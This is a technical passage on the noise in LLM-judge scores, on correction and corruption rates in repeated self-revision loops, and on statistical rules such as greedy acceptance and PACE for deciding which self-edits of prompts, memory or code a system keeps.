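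Most of the disagreement between runs comes from close comparisons. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the verdict never changed on 87.5% of the comparisons in one benchmark, but on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. A loop's successive drafts become more alike as it settles, so a loop that works by comparing them will have more close comparisons than a benchmark average suggests.

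Benchmark averages can also be stable when individual scores are not. *ListQA* (2026) reports that a judge scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Each model's average moved by less than 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, but 10% to 14% of the answers got different scores across the five runs. A loop that acts on one score at a time therefore receives a noisier signal than one that acts on averages.

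A more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models check summaries for factual errors. Taking the majority verdict from three runs improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Switching off random sampling made each judge's verdicts consistent but lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Without sampling, a judge makes the same mistake each time it scores the same text, so averaging repeated scores cannot remove it.

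Caching can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. In the first attempt to measure this noise for *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), 99.8% of the repeat scores were stored copies of earlier responses, so the noise appeared to be zero. Logging each response's identifier revealed the problem.

### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Sunkavalli's models scored each essay at least three times, which made it possible to separate random noise from errors that a judge repeats. These are the variances for 977 Portuguese essays, in squared points:

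| Source of variation | Variance | Removed by rescoring the same essay? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance differences between repeats | 1,877 | Yes |
| How severe the judge is overall | 4,048 | No |
| How severe the judge is on a particular essay question | 245 | No |
| How the judge reacts to a particular essay | 3,471 | No |

Rescoring can remove at most 19% of the total variance. Even unlimited rescoring would reduce a judge's typical deviation from the panel's average from 98 points to 88. These figures exclude any errors common to all 12 judges.

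A judge's overall severity is a bias in the loop's scores, but its error on a particular essay is harder to classify. If each revision changes the text a lot, this error also changes from round to round, and making smaller corrections (a smaller k) over more drafts can partly average it out, which rescoring the same draft can't do. If the drafts barely change, the error persists and acts as a bias.

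Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeated votes from one judge share most of their errors. The correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The withheld score may likewise share errors with the loop's own score if both come from the same judge, so a different model, a person or a direct measurement is a better source.

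Using several different judges removes more of the error. Anand found that averaging n judges divides the variance specific to each judge by n, as theory predicts, but leaves the errors they share. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, nine judges provided as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. At those correlations, adding more judges would never provide as much evidence as five independent judges in the first case or three in the second.

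Comparing a judge's scores with human scores can correct the judge's overall severity. Sunkavalli measured each judge's average offset on 100 essays that people had scored and subtracted it from the judge's other scores. The typical difference from the human scores fell from 191 points to 160, and using only ten essays lowered it to 167. The remaining difference includes variation in each judge's offset from essay to essay and errors in the human scores.

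The offset can change when a company updates the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a loop that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 partway through would treat the lower scores as a drop in the quality of its output. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions and calculated that rescoring the same 20 essays would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

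## Revising a draft repeatedly and deciding when to stop

A summary can be nearer to or further from its target length, but many drafts, such as answers to maths problems or programs that must pass tests, are either right or wrong. The natural measure of a loop that revises such drafts is the share that are right after each round. Revision can raise or lower this share because it corrects some wrong drafts and introduces errors into some right ones.

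### Two rates and an end point

An engineer can measure the effects of revision by running one round on tasks with known answers and comparing each answer before and after. The *correction rate*, c, is the share of wrong answers that the revision makes right. The *corruption rate*, γ, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

Let p<sub>t</sub> be the share of answers that are right after t rounds. In the next round, a fraction 1 − γ of the right answers stay right and a fraction c of the wrong ones become right, so

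p<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − γ)·p<sub>t</sub> + c·(1 − p<sub>t</sub>) = c + (1 − c − γ)·p<sub>t</sub>

Setting p<sub>t+1</sub> equal to p<sub>t</sub> gives the end point:

p* = c/(c + γ)

Each round multiplies the distance from p* by 1 − c − γ. This is the equation for the summary loop with prompt scores, with k = c + γ. Neither rate can exceed 1, so k is between 0 and 2, and accuracy settles unless revision changes nothing or flips every answer every round. Individual answers may keep changing after that, but accuracy holds steady because each round corrects as many answers as it corrupts.

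Another round of revision raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it corrupts, which means c(1 − p) > γp. Rearranging gives p < c/(c + γ), so revision helps only while accuracy is below the end point. Dividing the same inequality by γ(1 − p) gives c/γ > p/(1 − p), the break-even test in Liu and Meng's *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*.

The test gets stricter as accuracy rises. At 75% accuracy, c must be more than three times γ, and at 95% it must be more than 19 times γ. A loop at 95% accuracy that corrupts more than one in 19 right answers will lose accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

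Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same curve from the share of right answers that stay right (1 − γ) and the share of wrong answers that become right (c). The end point, which they call an upper bound, is one only for loops that start below it. In their experiments with Llama 3 8B, loops that started at 100% accuracy fell to the same level that loops starting at 0% reached.

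### The same 500 problems, revised in two ways

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had two open models, Llama 3.2 and a Mistral model, solve 500 arithmetic problems. Each model then solved them again after reading the other's worked solutions.

| | Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solutions | Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 0.838 | 0.346 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 32 of 81 (c = 0.395) | 263 of 327 (c = 0.804) |
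| Right answers corrupted | 114 of 419 (γ = 0.272) | 10 of 173 (γ = 0.058) |
| Accuracy after | 0.674 | 0.852 |
| Calculated accuracy after a second round | 0.619 | 0.922 |
| Calculated end point | 0.592 | 0.933 |

Revision lowered Llama's accuracy because Llama started well above its end point. Correcting all 81 answers it initially got wrong would not have made up for the 114 correct answers it lost. Mistral started far below its end point and gained 51 points, but using Llama's answers directly would have achieved nearly as much, since Llama had scored 0.838 without help.

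The last two rows of the table assume that c and γ stay the same in later rounds. Reitich ran only one round, and repeating that exact procedure would not follow the curve. Neither model was given its earlier answer when it solved a problem again, and neither sampled its words at random. In a second round, each model would therefore get the same input and produce the same answers, so c and γ would both fall to zero and accuracy would stay at 0.674 and 0.852.

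### Why the rates change

Even when each revision starts from the latest answer, c, the share of wrong answers that a round corrects, usually falls over successive rounds because the easiest errors disappear first. Suppose 100 answers are wrong. Each round has a 60% chance of correcting each of 50 answers, cannot correct the other 50, and never corrupts a right answer. On average, c is 0.30 in the first round, 0.17 in the second and 0.08 in the third. An engineer who measured only the first round and assumed c stayed constant would predict that all 100 answers would eventually be right, but 50 never will be. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* reports that in tests of repeated program repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task.

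Yang and colleagues found more constant rates. They asked eight models the same questions again for five rounds, showing each model only its latest answer. Rates measured in a single round closely predicted later accuracy across eight datasets, and both rates stayed nearly constant for Llama 3 8B. Each round leaves a fraction 1 − c − γ of the distance between the current accuracy and its end point. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this fraction was 0.596 for Llama 3 8B and 0.955 for Qwen2.5 7B. Five rounds therefore close 92% of the distance for Llama but only 21% for Qwen, so the Qwen result hardly tests the predicted end point.

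In the *Feedback Friction* experiments, c fell over ten rounds. The loop revised only wrong answers, so γ was zero, and accuracy would have approached 100% if c had stayed constant. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. It could see the correct answer and, for some datasets, a full solution, but software removed the final answer from its explanations. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed. On 30 competition maths problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below the accuracy they could have reached by using the feedback fully.

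Another model then classified the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the version and the dataset, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after feedback that their answers were wrong.

Raising the temperature each round helped little. Sampling 25 answers and discarding any that the model had already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target. The models' confidence did not predict which questions they would get stuck on, and different models got stuck on different questions. When a model gets stuck, passing the question to another model may therefore work better than giving the same model another round.

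The rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Reitich's arithmetic problems had five levels of complexity. For the Mistral model, rates averaged over all levels predicted accuracy on new problems with an average error of 0.8 percentage points when the mix stayed the same and 7.1 points when the test contained only one level. Using separate rates for each level reduced the second error to 3.8 points.

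Adding material to the model's input can also change the rates. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28, but it broke 100 when the input also included material written by Mistral.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most models are much worse at correcting an error in their own output than the same kind of error from an outside source. A value of c measured on drafts from other sources may therefore be too high for a model revising its own work. In the same study, adding the word "Wait" after a model's faulty output prompted more corrections.

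### Revising without outside feedback

Huang and colleagues (2024), whose results Reitich reanalyses, gave an early warning about self-correction. After GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 GSM8K problems, its number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, or 4% to 9% of them. From these totals alone, c, the fraction of wrong answers it corrected, could be anything from 0 to 1. When the researchers used the true answers to keep GPT-4 from revising right ones, the number rose to 195.

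Liu and Meng tested seven newer models on GSM8K, on harder maths problems and on questions that need several facts. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, and stayed level for o4-mini. It fell for the other four, including GPT-5. Only the three models that didn't lose accuracy had corruption rates below 0.5%.

Liu and Meng then told models to verify an answer before changing it. GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and its 6.2-point loss became a 0.2-point gain. (A 2% corruption rate can lower the score by at most two points per round, so the original loss probably built up over several rounds.) The instruction made little difference to models already below the 0.5% boundary. It prevented harm but produced almost no improvement, which would have required a higher c. Liu and Meng think raising c probably requires further training.

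The limit on γ depends on the model's accuracy, so the 0.5% boundary does not apply generally. Under the break-even rule, a loop with c = 0.1 can tolerate a corruption rate of 0.5% at 95% accuracy and 14% at 42% accuracy. One would expect a very low boundary for models that already answer most questions correctly.

On harder tasks, revision can help even when it often makes correct answers wrong. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models revise their answers once without outside feedback. The table shows two of the models on three kinds of task: logic puzzles, in which the model has to find values that make a formula true; BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The rates and end points are calculated from the published shares of answers that changed.

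| Task | Model | Right before | Right after | c | γ | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0.74 | 0 | 100% |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 0.58 | 0.01 | 99% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 34% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0% | 47.8% | 0.27 | 0.23 | 54% |
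| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 0.12 | 0.77 | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5% | 23.5% | 0.19 | 0.52 | 26% |

Gemini corrupted 23% of its correct answers on BBEH, about 46 times the 0.5% boundary, and still gained almost six points. Corruption rates on the logic puzzles are low, probably because the model can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the formula. Within BBEH, the average gain from revision was also larger on subtasks whose answers two judge models rated as easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65).

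On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude's revised answers were right 23% of the time when its first answer was right and 12% of the time when its first answer was wrong, so revising was close to guessing again. Claude also revised too much in the word game Codenames, where it replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

### Rules for stopping

| Rule | What the loop does | Main weakness |
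|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Stops after a set number of rounds | Treats finished and unfinished drafts alike |
| No-change test | Stops when the answer or its score stays the same | Wrong answers can also stay the same |
| Alternation test | Stops when an answer matches the one two rounds back but not the previous one | Does not show which of the two to keep |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier version if the score gets worse | Depends on the scorer |
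| External check | Stops when the draft passes tests or another independent check | Accepts wrong drafts that pass and revises right ones that fail |

In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) combined all of these except the external check in a system built on GPT-4. It gives each answer an error score from 0 to 1, based on agreement among five sampled solutions, the model's stated confidence and a check of each reasoning step. The loop stops after three rounds, or earlier if the score changes by less than 0.05. If the answers alternate, the system picks the one with the lowest error score. If the score rises by more than 0.1, it restores the previous version.

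Accuracy was 58.4% without revision, and 73.4%, 78.2%, 79.8% and 79.6% with limits of one, two, three and four rounds. The first three gains were 15.0, 4.8 and 1.6 points, each about a third of the one before. The two-rate model gives this pattern if c + γ is about two thirds, and it implies that all later rounds together would add less than a point. A limit of three rounds is therefore reasonable for this system, but a loop with smaller rates would need more rounds to get as close to its end point.

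The best competing method, Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions to check its draft, reached 73.6%. Wu and colleagues also report that CyberCorrect reduced "overshoot" by 41% compared with that method. Overshoot means that the system's own error score rose by more than 0.1 in some round, so it does not directly measure how many right answers became wrong. The published accuracies and correction rates imply that, over the whole process, CyberCorrect made 12.3% of the initially right answers wrong, compared with 15.5% for Chain-of-Verification, a reduction of about a fifth. Most of CyberCorrect's advantage came from correcting more wrong answers.

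It corrected 68.7% of them, so its break-even accuracy is about 85%. If the rates stayed the same, using the system on a model that was already 90% accurate would lower its accuracy.

Removing the part that decides when to stop lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, and removing rollback lowered it by 2.7. Removing the error detector lowered it by 7.4, so finding the errors mattered more than the stopping rules.

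These results come from a benchmark that Wu and colleagues built. GPT-4 wrote its 440 tasks, most with one deliberate error, and the system also ran on GPT-4. CyberCorrect's advantage over Chain-of-Verification was 6.2 points on this benchmark but 3.2 points on two public ones. CyberCorrect also used 14.7 model calls per task, compared with 6.2 for Chain-of-Verification. A lighter version with 7.3 calls scored 77.9% on Wu and colleagues' benchmark, so most of the benefit there did not depend on the extra calls.

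Rollback is useful because a loop's last draft may not be its best. In the maths problem described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 found the right answer in turn 3 and abandoned it after turn 6. But choosing the highest-scoring draft favours drafts that the scorer happened to overrate. If four equally good drafts receive independent scores with a typical error of σ, the highest score will be about one σ too high on average. Scoring the chosen draft again gives a fairer estimate, and rolling back only when the scores differ by a set minimum prevents many needless rollbacks. Neither precaution helps if a judge's scores rise while quality falls.

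Even an imperfect external check can change the outcome of a loop. Suppose a check passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the loop revises only those that fail. For Llama's 500 answers in Reitich's experiment, the loop would revise about 21 right answers and 65 wrong ones. If the same c and γ applied to these, revision would corrupt six of the right answers and correct 26 of the wrong ones. Accuracy would rise from 0.838 to 0.878 instead of falling to 0.674. The 16 wrong answers that passed the check would stay wrong however many rounds the loop ran.

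Model-written checks may reject many correct answers. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes code-revision methods that raised false alarms about correct programs on many problems and then revised those programs. With one of these methods, ConTested, the revised code was less accurate than the unrevised code in every round. ExeCRE discards tests derived from reference programs that it classifies as unreliable. This substantially reduced the false alarms, and accuracy did not fall in the early rounds.

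The break-even rule also applies to a single draft, with p as the probability that the draft is right. With Llama's rates in Reitich's experiment, revision makes sense only if that probability is below 59%, but the probability is hard to estimate. Liu and Meng tested a method that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop. It prevented harmful revisions, but asking the model for its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

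An engineer can set a fixed limit by running several rounds on tasks with known answers and counting the corrections and corruptions in each. Another round is worthwhile if corrections outnumber corruptions by more than chance would explain and the gain is large enough to justify running it. If corrections and corruptions were equally likely, their counts would typically differ by about the square root of their sum. For Llama's 32 corrections and 114 corruptions, that is 12, far less than the actual difference of 82. Showing that a corruption rate is low takes much more data. If a loop corrupts none of 600 right answers, the engineer can be 95% confident only that the corruption rate γ is below about 0.5%.

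## Deciding which changes to its own prompt, memory or code a system should keep

A bad revision spoils one draft, but a bad change to a system's prompt, memory or code affects every later output, including later changes. Most systems that edit themselves guard against this with some version of the same procedure:

1. Propose an edit, usually by showing a language model some of the system's failures.
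2. Test the edited version on a set of sample tasks.
3. Keep the edit if it scores higher than the current version, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat.

Keeping every edit that scores higher is called *greedy acceptance*.

GEPA, the prompt optimizer described earlier, runs each prompt that passes its small-batch test on a separate validation set. To choose which prompt to edit next, it finds the prompts with the best score on at least one validation task, drops any that another prompt beats overall, and picks at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on more tasks. Agrawal and colleagues compared this with always editing the best prompt so far. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, the original prompts averaged 48.8%, always editing the best prompt raised this to 54.9%, and GEPA reached 61.3%. Always editing the best prompt tended to use the whole budget refining one early success.

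The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the procedure to code but discards only agents that can no longer edit code. When choosing parents, it favors agents with high scores and few children. Zhang and colleagues saved computing time by testing in stages. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, each agent attempted ten tasks, then 50 more if it could still edit code. Agents that solved over 40% and ranked in the top two attempted another 140. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%.

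### Selection error

Suppose a system solves 50% of tasks, and ten edits change which tasks it solves without changing its true success rate. A score from 100 tasks is typically off by √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or five points. The largest of ten independent errors is on average 1.54 times the typical error, so the best edit appears to gain 7.7 points even though none of the ten helps. This is *selection error*, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The table gives the best edit's apparent gain, in points, for other numbers of tasks and useless edits.

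| Edits tested | 16 tasks each | 100 tasks each | 256 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.9 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 19.2 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 31 | 12.5 | 7.8 |

Edits differ in quality, so part of the highest-scoring edit's lead is usually real. If the edits' true effects have standard deviation s and their scoring errors are independent with standard deviation e, the real share of that edit's lead over the average edit is s²/(s² + e²), or half when s and e are equal.

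A system that tests one edit at a time can still mistake a harmful edit for an improvement. If an edit lowers the success rate by five points and the measured difference has a typical error of five points, the edit will score higher than the current version 16% of the time. In those cases, it appears to gain 2.6 points on average, which overstates its true effect by 7.6 points.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's search seems to have overstated the improvement on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both (14.0% and 14.2%), so the measured improvement was about 7.5 points larger on the search tasks than on the full benchmark.

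### How a lucky score blocks later improvements

Selection error also affects later decisions, because new edits must beat the winner's recorded score. Suppose the loop stores a score of 58% for a version whose true success rate is 50%, then tests an edit that raises the true rate to 55%. On 100 tasks, the edit has about a 24% chance of scoring 59% or more and being accepted. If the stored score had been an accurate 50%, the chance of acceptance would have been 82%.

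Rerunning the current version on the same tasks may not correct an inflated score, because those tasks may happen to suit that version. Drawing new tasks for every comparison removes this advantage, but it also makes bad edits more likely to be accepted. Suppose every proposed edit lowers the success rate by two percentage points, and the edited and current versions get different results on 20% of tasks. With 100 new tasks per comparison, about 29% of these edits would score higher than the current version by chance. Over 20 rounds, the loop would accept about six of them, log them as improvements, and lose about 12 percentage points.

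### Measuring the error in real loops

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured both effects. Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds. In each round, the model was given four of its failures and wrote four new instructions. The loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a set of selection tasks, which stayed the same throughout. To measure the real gain, Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. The figures below are averages over eight runs, in percentage points.

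| Model and task | Real gain, 16 selection tasks | Final score too high by | Real gain, 256 selection tasks | Final score too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, classifying questions | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, classifying questions | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, classifying bank queries | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, grade-school maths | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Testing each edit on 256 tasks instead of 16 made the reported scores much more accurate, but it took 16 times as many model calls and increased the real gain only for question classification. It also reduced the share of accepted edits that were damaging. With 16 tasks, 13 of the 69 accepted edits (19%) lowered accuracy on the unused questions by at least 1.8 points, compared with 17 of 150 (11%) with 256 tasks. A change of 1.8 points is about the smallest that can be reliably measured with those questions.

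Most of the proposed edits were poor. Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the unused questions in separate runs. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current version. When Hu and Tang simulated using 16 tasks to choose among these candidates, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead was real, depending on the model and task.

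The evidence that lucky scores block improvements is less clear. With 16 tasks, the measured gains of edits accepted in the first round were 9.1 points too high, close to the 9.0 that Hu and Tang's model predicted. For edits that replaced an already selected instruction, the measured gains were 5.2 points too high, while the model predicted 9.7. A lucky score for the current instruction would produce this difference, because that score is subtracted from every measured gain. But it is uncertain whether the loops missed anything useful. Late in some runs, 16% of candidates did better than the current instruction on the unused questions, while only 1.7% beat it on the selection tasks. Most of those improvements were too small to distinguish from zero. In the one setting where Hu and Tang drew new selection tasks every round, the final gain did not increase, but they made only three runs.

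The error persisted with newer models and more elaborate optimizers. Hu and Tang ran GEPA with Qwen3.5-4B answering the questions and Qwen3.8-27B rewriting the prompt. With 16 validation tasks, the apparent gain from GEPA's scores was 38.8 points on question classification, but the real gain was 19.2. On bank queries, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. Using 256 validation tasks brought the apparent and real gains within three points of each other but did not increase the real gain. Validation then used so many of the permitted calls that GEPA could propose only about a tenth as many edits. The error does not affect GEPA's published gains, which Agrawal and colleagues measured on separate test questions.

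The remedy that needs the fewest extra evaluations is a set of audit tasks that the loop never uses for selection. In runs with 16 selection tasks, the total gain calculated from a loop's own scores was typically off by 15.5 points. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 audit tasks reduced this error to 5.7 points and removed the average bias. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop had already used. However, an error of 5.7 points is still about as large as the average real gain in those runs. If two versions get different results on 20% of tasks, measuring a four-point gain with a typical error of two points takes about 500 tasks.

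### Decisions based on three trials

GEPA's first test is much smaller than any of these. By default, an edit has to beat its parent on a batch of only three tasks. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li et al., 2026) used GEPA to edit the prompt and tools of an agent that plays text-based household games, and compared batches of three and ten games. Some edits broke the agent's tool file, which lowered the agent's success rate by 12.7 points. With three games per decision, GEPA accepted four of nine edits that broke the file and 36 of 87 that kept it intact, so the test hardly distinguished them. With ten games, it accepted none of 12 edits that broke the file and 29 of 74 that kept it intact, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the study's many comparisons.

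Playing only three games also makes it hard for a good edit to succeed. A parent that wins 88% of its games wins all three about 69% of the time, and then no edit can score higher. With ten games, the parent wins all ten about 28% of the time.

### Stricter acceptance rules

A loop can also require stronger evidence before it accepts an edit. Hu and Tang tested three such rules with 16 selection tasks:

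- *McNemar's test* considers only tasks where the two versions disagree. The edit has to win more of these than chance would produce 5% of the time.
- *Select-then-confirm* chooses the best edit on half the tasks and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.
- A *Bayes gate* uses the effects of edits in a pilot run to estimate how much of a measured gain is real, and accepts an edit if that estimate is positive.

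None of the alternatives reliably beat greedy acceptance over a whole run. The Bayes gate finished 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance on average and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind, though both differences could be due to chance. McNemar's test finished 7.4 and 12.3 points behind on the two question-classification settings. With so few tasks, it accepts an edit only if the edit wins at least five more tasks than it loses, an apparent gain of 31 points, so it rejected many edits that would have helped.

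ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that can use a different number of tasks for each edit. It is *anytime-valid*, which means that the loop can check the result after every task and stop early without increasing the risk of a false acceptance. (Repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test does increase that risk.) PACE works like a series of bets:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Run the current and edited versions on the same task. If both succeed or both fail, go on to the next task.
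3. If only the edited version succeeds, multiply the stake by 1.5. If only the current version succeeds, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the edit as soon as the stake reaches 20. Reject it if the tasks run out first.

If the edit is no better than the current version, a win is at most as likely as a loss. The average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the stake does not grow on average. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The loop therefore has at most a 5% chance of accepting a given useless edit. This limit applies to each edit separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless edits could accept about five.

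ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts, with 40 reused tasks for selecting edits and 120 separate tasks for auditing them. In one experiment, the models sampled their words at random and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these were false, meaning they did not raise accuracy on the audit tasks. PACE and the two other statistical tests each kept fewer than one edit per run. Many of the false edits did little harm. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model lost 4.9 points, but the largest ended where it started.

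In a second experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would be a large, real improvement. PACE removed it and changed nothing else. Greedy acceptance kept three or more edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them were false. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points with little variation between runs, while greedy acceptance gained 54 on average and varied widely.

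PACE misses smaller improvements. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14. An edit needs at least eight more wins than losses to pass, which 16 tasks rarely provide, as Hu and Tang point out. Extra tasks do not always help. Each loss cancels nearly two wins, so the stake tends to shrink unless the edit wins more than 63% of the disagreements. An edit that fixes 12 tasks in every 100 and breaks eight gains four points but wins only 60% of the disagreements, and PACE would reject more than half of such edits even with unlimited tasks. Betting a smaller share of the stake each time would make these gains easier to detect, but large improvements would then take longer to pass.

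The two studies reach different conclusions about greedy acceptance partly because their systems had different amounts of room to improve. ZayxShawn's first experiment offered little to gain, so rejecting almost every change was the best policy. Hu and Tang's loops started from a one-sentence instruction, and on question classification they lost more by rejecting good edits than by accepting bad ones. An engineer might therefore use greedy acceptance for the first few rounds, when large gains are likely, and a stricter test once the system works well. Neither study tested this combination.

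### Does failure feedback direct the edits?

The procedure assumes that showing a system its failures leads to useful edits. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested this using the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. For most edits, the system had chosen one of the parent agent's failed tasks at random and based its proposal on that failure. If the failure directed the edit, the new agent should have solved that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Across 145 edits, the new agents solved the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the others 11.6%. The difference could be due to chance, but the test would almost certainly have detected a ten-percentage-point advantage for the chosen task.

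A typical edit on SWE-bench fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. A simulation of the search used edits whose true effects averaged zero, with the amount of variation seen in the logs. The median best score across these simulations was 51%, compared with 50% for the real system. Repeated selection among edits that fix some tasks and break others could therefore explain the whole improvement, although the simulation doesn't rule out other explanations.

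The design of the Darwin Gödel Machine may also have weakened the effect of feedback. One model reads the failure and is instructed to write a general proposal, and the agent that edits the code is never shown the failed task. When He gave small models their failures directly, feedback had more effect. Qwen3-4B corrected its answer to a question 20 percentage points more often after being shown its own failure on that question than after being shown a similar failure. For Phi-4-mini the difference was 6.7 points, which could be due to chance.

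Repairing the chosen failure did not always improve the system. In another of He's experiments, edits fixed the question shown 52% of the time and other failed questions 27% of the time, but overall accuracy fell by 19 points. Many edits had rewritten the instruction that controlled the length and format of answers, and more than half of the newly wrong answers were cut off, incomplete or in the wrong format. In a later experiment, He kept that instruction out of the editable text, and average losses were at most one point. He's loops improved when many failures had the same cause. After eight rounds, they gained 13 to 15 points by removing a planted rule that rounded numbers, but almost nothing when they started from a prompt without such a fault. GEPA did about as well as the simpler loops in both cases.

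### Edits that pay off later

An edit can lower the score at first but make later improvements possible. Two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A rule that keeps only edits that raise the score would have discarded both. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence for keeping an archive, but the drops may have been noise, because each agent was tested only once and a score from 60 tasks is typically off by about six points.

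Another version, which always edited the latest working agent, reached a best score of only 23%. But this version ignored scores when choosing what to edit, so the comparison does not show how an archive would perform against greedy acceptance.

An agent's score may be a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be. In He's analysis, agents with higher scores did not make better edits. But agents that edited themselves produced a working successor in 49% of attempts on SWE-bench, compared with 33% when the original agent made every edit. Some of the benefit of self-editing therefore came from having more working candidates to select from.

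Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) built the *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which estimates an agent's potential from the benchmark results of the agent and all its descendants. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. According to The Decoder, this method addresses the problem that a high-scoring agent may have weaker descendants than a lower-scoring one.

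For example, suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solve 40 of 100, while agent B solves 24 of 60 and its descendants 60 of 100. A has the better individual score (50% against 40%), but pooling each agent's results with its descendants' gives 44% for A's clade and 53% for B's. The search would therefore favour B, but not always choose it. It uses Bayesian sampling, which draws a plausible value for each clade from the range that fits its results. Clades with few results have a wide range, so they are still chosen sometimes.

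On SWE-bench and Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents while using fewer CPU hours. The agents it found also worked well on other coding benchmarks and with other language models. Wang and colleagues connect the method to the original Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of every clade (an agent and its descendants) could imitate that program. The real system can only estimate these values, and its estimate for an agent without descendants depends entirely on that agent's own results.

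The results of an edited agent's descendants arrive many rounds after the edit. As with the choice among fixed prompts, this delay does not make the search unstable, because the archive keeps each agent unchanged.

### Sudden loss of accumulated memory

A system that keeps its memory as one long text can lose almost all of it in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case. An agent was working on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, and a language model rewrote the agent's entire memory after each step. By step 60, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no memory.

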